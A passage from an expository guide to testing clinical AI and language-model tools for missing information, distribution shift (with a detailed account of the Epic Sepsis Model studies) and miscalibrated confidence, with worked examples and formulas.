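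*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) checks such cases by working out the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow. Here these are 1 and 3, on either side of the threshold of 2, so the tool should ask or abstain. If she also had diabetes, the range would be 2 to 4, and the tool should answer because she would be at high risk whatever the missing value was. Abstaining on every incomplete record would delay treatment for patients whose risk is already clear.

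Treating missing values as normal sometimes works well across a whole group. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* did this for its organ-failure scores when there was no earlier measurement to carry forward. These scores separated patients who died within 30 days from survivors better than scores that used statistical estimates of the missing values. That may well be because doctors skipped tests they expected to be normal. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* also scored unmeasured items as zero, and bilirubin was missing for over a third of its patients. It warns that its scores probably understate how ill the patients were. Even a rule that ranks a group well can be badly wrong about an individual patient, such as the woman with the blank stroke field.

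### Deleting and delaying facts

The simplest test starts with complete cases whose right answers are known. Testers run the tool on each complete case, then rerun it with one field deleted at a time. This shows which deletions change the answer and whether the tool flags the missing field. Testers can then delete 10%, 25% and 50% of the fields and plot accuracy against the share removed.

In real records, fields often go missing together. *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results* found that one Japanese hospital often grouped a particular liver test with two others on its order form, while another hospital didn't. *Using set visualisation to find and explain patterns of missing values* traced a gap in three date fields in English hospital data to maternity records. A second round of tests should therefore delete the groups of fields that go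 missing together where the tool will be used.

To test how the tool handles a late data feed, testers hold back one source, such as laboratory results, and run the tool when the doctor would need it. The tool should show that the results are pending. Testers then release the results and run the tool again, and its advice should change if the results justify a change.

When a reading is late, the previous one can be a poor substitute. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* simulated gaps in patients' readings and recalculated an early warning score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs. Filling the gaps changed the points in 1–2% of simulations for heart rate and temperature, and in up to 8% for blood oxygen. For several vital signs, repeating the last reading distorted the points more than leaving the gap empty. Drawing a straight line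 across the gap did better, but a live tool can't do that because the line requires the first reading after the gap.

### Removing the decisive fact

A stricter test removes the fact that settles the case, so the only right response is to ask for it or abstain. Watanabe and colleagues built 94 cases from 16 medical scores and tested each of eight language models only on the scores it could explain correctly. With complete information and a plain instruction, the models were right in 93–100% of cases. When the missing items could have changed the answer, GPT-5.2 correctly abstained in only 11% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick did best, at 64%.

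Watanabe and colleagues checked 125 wrong answers that came with written reasoning. In 102, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item, most often by treating an unmentioned problem as absent. A strongly worded instruction to abstain when unsure raised Llama's score on the undecidable cases to 86%, but lowered its score from 81% to 62% on incomplete cases that could still be decided. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers suggest that the method would suit other high-stakes fields, but they tried it only in medicine.

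*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer models by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Four language models then judged whether each reply acknowledged the gap or gave a confident answer anyway. Excluding each model's verdicts on its own replies, the rate of confident answers ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

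The choice of judge made a large difference. GPT-5.5's rate was 14% when it judged its own replies and 30% when the other three models judged them. Two independent doctors also rated a sample of 50 replies. The stricter doctor found 52% appropriately cautious and the other found 70%, while the model judges accepted 66% to 84%. A hospital that uses a language model to mark this kind of test should have its own doctors mark a sample too.

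*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) uses "reasoning from silence" to mean recognising that a patient may have a symptom nobody has asked about. In the 1,000 simulated headache consultations it describes, leading models did not become more cautious as the patient's history became sparser.

Tests should also score asking and abstaining separately. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) let three models decide a case, ask for information or pass the case to a doctor. Given identical evidence, the models chose different actions in 137 of 200 cases. For one model, Qwen, the researchers compared these three options with a choice between deciding and abstaining. Adding the option to ask prevented some wrong decisions but also some right ones.

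### What to measure

Accuracy against the share of facts removed is a useful first plot, but it rewards lucky guesses. If the 78-year-old had never had a stroke, "not high risk" would count as correct even though the tool had no basis for it. Two further rates address this. The rate of asking for the decisive fact is

cases where the tool asks for that fact ÷ cases from which testers removed it

and the rate of unsupported answers is

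cases the tool answers ÷ cases that the remaining facts don't settle

Suppose testers remove any mention of a blood thinner from 100 head-injury cases in which taking one determines whether the patient needs a scan. The tool asks about medication in 30% of the cases, says only that more information may be needed in 25%, and gives an unsupported risk estimate in 45%. The vague replies are safer than a wrong estimate, but a doctor can't tell from them what to ask. As with the abstention rate, testers also need to count how often the tool asks or abstains when the case already includes the facts needed to decide.

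### Revealing a case in stages

In a deletion test, the tool answers from the facts that remain, whereas in a staged test it has to decide what to find out. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged test built from 20 invented cases of blood cancer and run on 32 language models.

Each case had three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final stage with genetic results and the full treatment history. In each round, the model could request one piece of information at a time or commit to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. One language model matched the requests to the case file, and five copies of the same model marked the answers by majority vote. Their marks agreed fairly closely with those of a blood cancer specialist.

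Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when they made fewer than two requests on average. They often did not read the genetic results that treatment depended on.

Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in seeking information rather than in medical knowledge. The correlation fits that view but doesn't establish it, because a model with better medical knowledge would also make better requests. Giving the same models the complete files would help separate the two explanations, but every run in the study used staged disclosure.

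The most common reasoning errors were stopping the search after one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly, and sticking to a first impression. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 212 were still wrong or incomplete in the last. About half of the 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round no longer earned full marks in the last, mostly because it required a more exact subtype, so the extra information probably didn't make the models worse.

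These errors were hard to see in the models' written reasoning. The study's evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, found errors in only 8.8% of the reasoning records it checked and rated 91% of the records high quality. Its list of errors didn't include incomplete work-ups, which the study measured separately. A doctor reading the reasoning could find each step sensible and not notice that the model never requested the genetic results. The cases were unusually difficult and came from one specialty, so the scores don't predict how the models would do on a routine ward.

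### When the facts are there but played down

Patients can also mislead a tool without leaving anything out. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. In one version, the patient gave a full, neutral account. In the other, the patient believed a wrong diagnosis and stressed the facts that supported it, but still gave the facts against it.

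Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points across six models. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%, the same as guessing among four options. More than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's own wrong diagnosis. Prompts that warned the models about bias helped little, but passing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model recovered much of the loss for most models. All six models are now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. The test design is still useful because a check for blank fields would not flag these patient accounts.

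### Are the deleted cases realistic?

Random deletion can produce cases that no doctor would ever see. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened conversations and found that 24 broke off in the middle of a word. Fourteen could still be answered, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks where medical caution wasn't the right standard. A broken-off word may also help a model detect the gap in a way that a blank field wouldn't. In a related test on short exam questions, models appeared to answer recklessly in 86–92% of cases when the patient's description was removed, but many of those questions made sense without it.

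Deleting fields at random also simulates only data that are missing completely at random, but whether a real field is missing often depends on how ill the patient is. *Prevalence of Missing Data in the National Cancer Database* reports that 33.9% of lung cancer patients with missing fields survived two years, compared with 43.5% of those with complete records. A test that starts from complete records may therefore use healthier patients than the tool will handle in practice.

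Testers can avoid much of this by replaying real gaps instead of inventing them. If the hospital logs when each fact reached the record, testers can reconstruct the record as it stood at 2:10 a.m., run the tool on it, and use the fuller record from the next day to judge whether the tool's advice was right. None of the language-model tests described here did this.

Random deletion is still worth doing first, because it is easy and shows which fields the tool depends on. If the tool rates the man with the head injury "low risk" both with and without his medication list, the hospital can tell that something is wrong without simulating a realistic pattern of gaps. Replay also misses gaps that nobody ever fills. If the man's list arrived the next morning, the replay set would include his case, but a patient whose blood thinner no clinic had recorded would still look like a patient who took none.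 To find such patients, someone would have to ask a sample of all patients what they take.

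## When the cases in use differ from the cases in the test

The decision tool that rated the man with the head injury "low risk" may have done well in tests on younger patients with complete records. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a tool was built or tested on and the cases it is used on.

### Three things that can change

Let x be everything the tool receives about a case, and y the right answer. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each combination occurs, and it splits in two ways:

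p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed while the other changes. With p for the test cases and q for the cases in use:

Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x)

Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y)

Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), but q(x) = p(x)

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct way to label them does not. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner that makes darker images, but a bleed should still be labeled as a bleed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night.

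Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs. It happens, for example, when a tool moves from a trauma centre, where a fifth of head-injury patients have a bleed, to a walk-in clinic, where hardly any do.

In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. A revised guideline might require a scan for a patient who didn't need one the week before. A retrieval tool can fetch the old edition, while a decision tool trained on past decisions has the old rule built in. Concept shift also happens without a rule change. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a case in which a traffic-signal controller receives the same car count for each lane as it did in training, but traffic develops quite differently over the next few minutes.

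A hospital can notice that its images have become darker without knowing any diagnoses. But if the rule for the correct answer changes, the patients look the same as before, so someone has to compare the tool's answers with the correct answers under the new rule.

When a tool moves to a new site, the three kinds of change usually occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at Duke University, where the model came from, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. The Emory patients were also younger than Duke's, and those in the third dataset were older. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues against assuming that p(y | x) stays fixed when the inputs change, because an unmeasured factor can affect both.

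### Same accuracy, far fewer true alarms

Label shift can make a tool much less useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose a tool flags head-injury patients who may have a bleed, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| | Bleeds in 20% of patients | Bleeds in 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Missed bleeds | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
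| Correctly passed | 720 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |

The last row, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is

sensitivity × frequency ÷ [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

A doctor who acts on an alarm is right about two times in three at the first hospital, but only one time in six at the second. Accuracy stays at exactly 90% only because sensitivity and specificity are equal here. When they differ, accuracy also changes, but usually much less than the share of alarms that are correct.

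Sensitivity and specificity may change between sites, although the arithmetic assumes they stay the same. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that the frequency of a disease's causes varies between sites. A clinic with few bleeds may see mostly small ones after minor falls, which could be harder to detect than the bleeds a trauma centre sees after car crashes.

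### A weak group that was there all along

Hidden stratification, in which the average conceals a weak group, can look like a shift even though nothing has changed. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 198,494 patient visits in the Mass General Brigham hospital system. They measured AUROC, the chance that the tool scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

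The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, a group that included most of the patients with sepsis. About two thirds of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, almost none of whom had sepsis. Telling a very ill inpatient from someone with a sprained wrist is easy, and those easy comparisons raised the overall figure.

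A new training set from the same hospitals wouldn't necessarily fix this. Monitoring for change wouldn't reveal it, because nothing has changed, so the only way to see it is to report results separately for each group. The weak group does become a shift problem if the hospital later uses the tool only on its wards, where every case is an admitted patient.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test. They compared the scores, which the model updates every 15 minutes, with what happened to patients in about 38,500 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019.

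Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and only 12% of its alerts were right. Specificity was 83%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 80%. Since 7% of patients had sepsis, a model that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate.

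The workload depended on how staff used the alerts. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff who reassessed a patient every time the score crossed the threshold would have assessed 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. A spokesperson also told TechTarget, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of cases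 and would have missed more, and AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The argument about tuning is better, and a single hospital's data couldn't settle it.

The external test changed both the patients and the way the tool was evaluated, so its 0.63 doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

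A later study from Michigan suggests that the model's score depended heavily on when its predictions were made. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the first version scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they stopped at the order for a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect a doctor's suspicion. A tool that relies on such inputs will look accurate but add little, because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

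Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 227,091 visits across four US health systems, while the first version computed scores in the background for comparison. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning at Tufts Medicine, near Boston.

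| Version and place | AUROC per stay | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| First, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Second, tuned, same four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Second, tuned, Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Second, untuned, Tufts, 2024 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

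The second version is clearly better than the first, which it beat on the same patients at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites. But most of its alerts are still false, and results differ a lot between sites. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so copying another hospital's setting could be a serious mistake. The model did worst at the two large referral hospitals, where patients are more complex. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which on its own should have made a larger share of Michigan's alerts correct, but the share was smaller (13% against 20%).

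These scores also overstate the model's performance. Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when they tested every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. Measured this way, the model gave 24 false alerts for every true one, instead of 6. The usual method scores each stay once, and patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The drop is larger than at other sites. Dutta and colleagues, who also looked eight hours ahead, got an AUROC of 0.84 with a locally tuned model. The two studies also weighted their predictions differently.

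Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms caused later, useful alerts to be muted. Their study is a preprint from one hospital system, but other hospitals could run the same check before muting repeat alerts.

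### Another site, later cases, the worst group

Testing at a second site is the most obvious way to look for shift. The sepsis studies show that it can uncover a lot, but also that one extra site may not be enough. A hospital that had read only MetroHealth's 0.92 would have expected too high a score in Michigan. The second site may also be too similar to the first. Natali and colleagues offer a free tool that plots a model's performance on outside data against how closely those data resemble the training data. Outside datasets can also have gaps. The third breast dataset contained only two benign cases, so it provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

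Testing on later cases from the same site catches changes in equipment, staff habits and patients since the developers collected their data, but not changes that happen after the test.

If a test case was online before a language model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, that text may include the answer. The model's score would then partly reflect memorisation, which won't help with new patients. Testers can compare scores on two sets of cases of similar difficulty, one published before the cutoff and one after. A lower score on the later set suggests memorisation, unless those cases are harder. Scores on the later set can still be too high, because a case report can retell an old case, and a tool that searches the web can find the published answer. A hospital's own recent, unpublished cases avoid most of these problems. A law firm could use its own closed files in the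 same way.

Worst-subgroup reporting means publishing the lowest score among a set of named groups next to the average. It is useful, but the lowest score can be noise. In Dutta and colleagues' results, the worst figure is an AUROC of 0.04 for women admitted from obstetrics, under one of the three definitions of sepsis, and it rests on a single patient. Testers should therefore choose the groups in advance and report the number of positive cases beside each group's score. Worst-subgroup reporting also misses groups that nobody records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found considerable drops in performance for patients with other illnesses and for images of only adequate quality, and notes that hospitals may not routinely record either.

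### Simulating a shift

Testers can also create a shift by altering existing cases. ModelAuditor, which Kuhn and Buettner (2025) describe in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automates this for medical images. The user supplies a trained model and some sample images and answers questions about where the model will be used. The program then uses a debate between two copies of a language model to choose the measures and to select realistic alterations from a set of 22, which includes changes in brightness, zoom, blur and image compression. It applies the chosen alterations at several strengths and writes a report. An audit took 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and cost less than 50 US cents.

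Kuhn and Buettner tried the audit on a well-known model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, specifying that rural clinics would use the model with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness cut the model's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The model was also overconfident, and it worked best when the lesion was central and slightly enlarged, which would be true of few phone pictures. According to the audit's plain-language summary, the model would miss one in three melanomas in typical clinic lighting. But a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half, so anyone using such a report should check the wording against the numbers.

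The researchers then ran the melanoma model on images from other hospitals, with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, and its AUROC fell by over 15%. The drop fits the audit's predictions, but lighting and framing may not have caused all of it, because the patients differed as well. In tests on three kinds of medical image, retraining on the alterations that ModelAuditor suggested recovered only 15–25% of the performance lost to real shifts.

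The catalogue only alters images, so it covers only one kind of shift, changed inputs. Testers can simulate the other two kinds without special software. To simulate a rarer disease, they remove some of the positive cases from the test set and recalculate the results. To simulate a revised guideline, they relabel the old cases under the new rule and count how many of the tool's answers are now wrong.

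### Silent running and monitoring

In silent running, the tool processes live cases and stores its answers without showing them to anyone treating the patients. Dutta and colleagues did this for nearly six months before their hospitals considered switching the alerts on. The method tests the tool on real patients, with the real gaps in the record and delays, and the tool can't influence the outcomes it is judged on. It doesn't show what staff would do with the alerts, and it covers only the period in which it runs. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the model's weekly performance, but they ran it from March to August and so missed the winter.

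It can be hard to run a tool silently once staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their hospitals were already using the alerts to care for patients.

After a tool's release, a hospital can monitor its inputs, its outputs and whether its answers are right. The inputs and outputs are available immediately. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts from the first Epic model jumped at 24 US hospitals even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients, as Michigan Medicine reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Counting alerts would have revealed the change within days, but not whether the extra alerts were false or the patients were sicker.

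Outcomes show whether the tool's answers were right, but they arrive later, and someone has to pay for the checking. When a rule changes, the inputs and outputs may both still look normal, so detecting concept shift requires an expert to regularly mark a sample of cases afresh.

### Changes the supplier or the tool brings about

A supplier's update can make old test results worthless even when the patients stay the same, because the hospital now has a tool it hasn't tested. Strictly, this isn't distribution shift, since p(x, y) hasn't changed. Michigan's alert threshold for the first Epic model was 6, while Epic recommended starting at 25 for the second. A hospital that installed the new version and kept the old threshold would have had a very different alarm.

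Language models could change just as sharply. On Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic questions, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost always answered and ChatGPT Astra usually abstained, so a product that switched from one to the other would differ greatly in how often it declined to answer. Buyers should ask for a fixed version and notice of any change, and keep a private set of cases to rerun after each change. That set will miss faults in anything it doesn't cover, and its cases will be out of date after a few years.

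A tool can also change the practice it is measured against. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, making the patient more likely to count as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy. The effect was probably small in this study, because sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived and staff had already been getting alerts from the old one. Alerts can also lower measured accuracy, because when early treatment prevents sepsis, the records show a false alarm.

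Results from silent running are worth keeping because they provide a baseline from before the tool had any influence. That baseline soon becomes outdated as patients and practice change for reasons unrelated to the tool.

### Nobody can test every future shift

Kuhn and Buettner accept that even a large catalogue of simulated shifts can never be exhaustive, so the shift that does the damage may be one that nobody thought to test. *Causality matters in medical imaging* adds that, without assumptions about how new data differ from old, a model's performance on the new data can be arbitrarily poor. The paper proposes naming the mechanism behind a difference, because under particular, stated mechanisms it is possible to say when a model will still work.

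A buyer can also test a tool on a limited list of shifts. One failure on a likely shift is enough to delay a release. A pass supports a limited claim, for example that the head-injury tool keeps a sensitivity of at least 90% for patients up to the age of 95 when their records are complete. That claim doesn't cover patients on a new kind of blood thinner. But the hospital learns from the test which conditions the claim depends on, and most of those are easy to monitor.

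| Named shift | Test before release | What to watch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | Score the over-80s separately | Ages of patients each month |
| Bleeds become rarer | Recalculate the share of true alarms at 5%, 2% and 1% | Share of scans that show a bleed |
| Revised guideline | Mark old cases again under the new rule | Publication of a new edition |
| Supplier's update | Rerun the private set of cases | Version number |

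Shifts also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the assumption of a pure covariate shift or a pure label shift as insufficient for common tasks. A tool might cope with older patients and with late medication lists but fail on older patients whose lists are late, like the man with the head injury. Testing every pair from a list of ten shifts takes 45 more runs, which is feasible in a simulation on stored cases, though many pairs will include too few real patients to give a reliable score.

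## When the tool's stated confidence misleads

The doctor who sent the man with the head injury home saw "low risk" on her screen, with no indication of how likely the estimate was to be right. A supplier could add a confidence figure, such as "80%". But even if the tool were right for exactly 80% of patients overall, it could be right for only 40% of those whose medication lists arrive late.

### Three things people call confidence

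A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, by giving every candidate a probability. Its internal probability for an answer is the one it gave to the option it chose. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that lists three diseases of the mouth by number and asks for the number alone. Software then turns the model's raw scores for the K options into probabilities:

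p(k) = exp(score of k) ÷ [exp(score of 1) + … + exp(score of K)]

A stated figure is the confidence level a model writes when asked how sure it is. It is text like the rest of the answer, and it tends to be a round number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on one task, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

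Tone is the third kind, and often the only one a reader gets. An answer without a hedge such as "probably" suggests no doubt, but in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal probability. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models medical exam questions with the right option removed. Mistral-7B, a small model, stated an average confidence of 99.8%, while its internal probability averaged 65.7%. GPT-4o's two figures were much closer, at 86% and 88%.

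In the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the two, stated confidence was often slightly closer to the truth than the internal probability. If a model has just written "the answer should be C", it will give C a very high probability next, even if C's probability was lower earlier. Some suppliers also hide internal probabilities, so a hospital may have to use the stated figure.

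### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A perfectly calibrated tool satisfies, for every value of p,

P(answer is right | stated confidence is p) = p

A calibrated tool can be inaccurate. If it is right on 60% of cases and states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Another tool might state 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one. Its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated.

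AUROC, which the sepsis studies used for risk scores, can also measure how well a tool's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models' tone had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

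ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score works on single answers. With c for the stated confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a tool that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. If a tool states confidence c in an answer whose true chance of being right is q, its expected score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c². This is lowest when c = q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

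A risk–coverage curve shows what happens if the tool answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold:

Coverage = answers given ÷ all cases

Risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

Testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and plot risk against coverage. If confidence ranks answers well, risk starts low and rises as the tool answers more cases. Halving every confidence figure would ruin calibration but leave the curve unchanged, because the curve depends only on the order of the answers.

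### How an error of zero can hide a 40-point gap

Suppose a tool states 80% confidence in its answer for each of 100 patients, 20 of whom have incomplete records, and gets 80 answers right. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

| Records | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
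| Complete | 80 | 72 | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Incomplete | 20 | 8 | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The two errors cancel because four times as many patients have complete records as incomplete ones. A doctor treating a patient with an incomplete record sees a stated confidence of 80% when the right figure is 40%.

Suppose a second tool gives the same answers but states 90% confidence on the complete cases and 40% on the incomplete ones. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the first tool. If the second tool abstained on every case below 90%, its error rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and it would still answer 80 cases. No threshold helps the first tool, because all its answers have the same confidence.

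Testers can expose the problem by calculating ECE separately for complete and incomplete records, which here gives 0.10 and 0.40. They can also record the tool's stated confidence during a deletion test. If removing the medication list lowers accuracy but doesn't change the stated confidence, that confidence doesn't reflect the missing information.

### What measurements from 2025 and 2026 found

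Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on trivia, science, logic, reading and other questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Their confidence was too high on the hard logic questions and too low on the easier science and reading ones.

The researchers asked models to estimate a person's likely age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. Each model also gave the chance that its estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which varied the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The true chances came from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' stated chance was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models' confidence changed too little as the task got harder. A tool with the same flaw would understate its accuracy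 on routine patients and overstate it on unusual ones, much like the tool in the example above.

The reasoning models were hardly more accurate than the chat models on this task (54% against 53%), but they were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses 200 private multiple-choice questions, found that calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but that newer models were not always better calibrated.

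A tool that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may also become poorly calibrated when no listed answer is right. Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked 500 medical exam questions, then asked them again with the right option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Right on ordinary questions | Confidence on them | Abstained with right option removed | Confidence then | Wrong with high confidence then |
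|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

High confidence here means above 80%. GPT-5 was almost perfectly calibrated on the ordinary questions. With the right option gone, it picked a wrong one four times in five, and its confidence fell by only 12 points. It abstained less than GPT-4o but was much less often sure of a wrong answer, so which of the two is safer depends partly on whether the doctor sees the figure. (The paper's results for a fifth model, Llama 3, contradict each other.)

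The test is a little unfair to the models. The questions still contained enough information to answer them, so when a model worked out the right answer and found it missing from the options, no option described the problem. The researchers also counted it as a failure when the models stayed just as confident after being warned that details might be incomplete. That confidence was arguably correct, because the warnings removed no facts and accuracy barely changed. The models tested are also no longer current.

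*Wrong with Confidence* found a similar result for questions that didn't make clear who or what they were about. When the models answered these questions anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, but they hedged those wrong answers about as often as wrong answers to clear questions. The models first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

Clinical tasks can be harder still. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that on medical images that needed several steps of reasoning, the stated confidence of two small models didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025), two models checked clinical trial reports against a standard checklist. The general model had an ECE of 0.777, and the medically trained model did little better at 0.742. Errors that large mean very few confident answers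 were marked correct, so the marking is worth checking before anyone generalises from these results.

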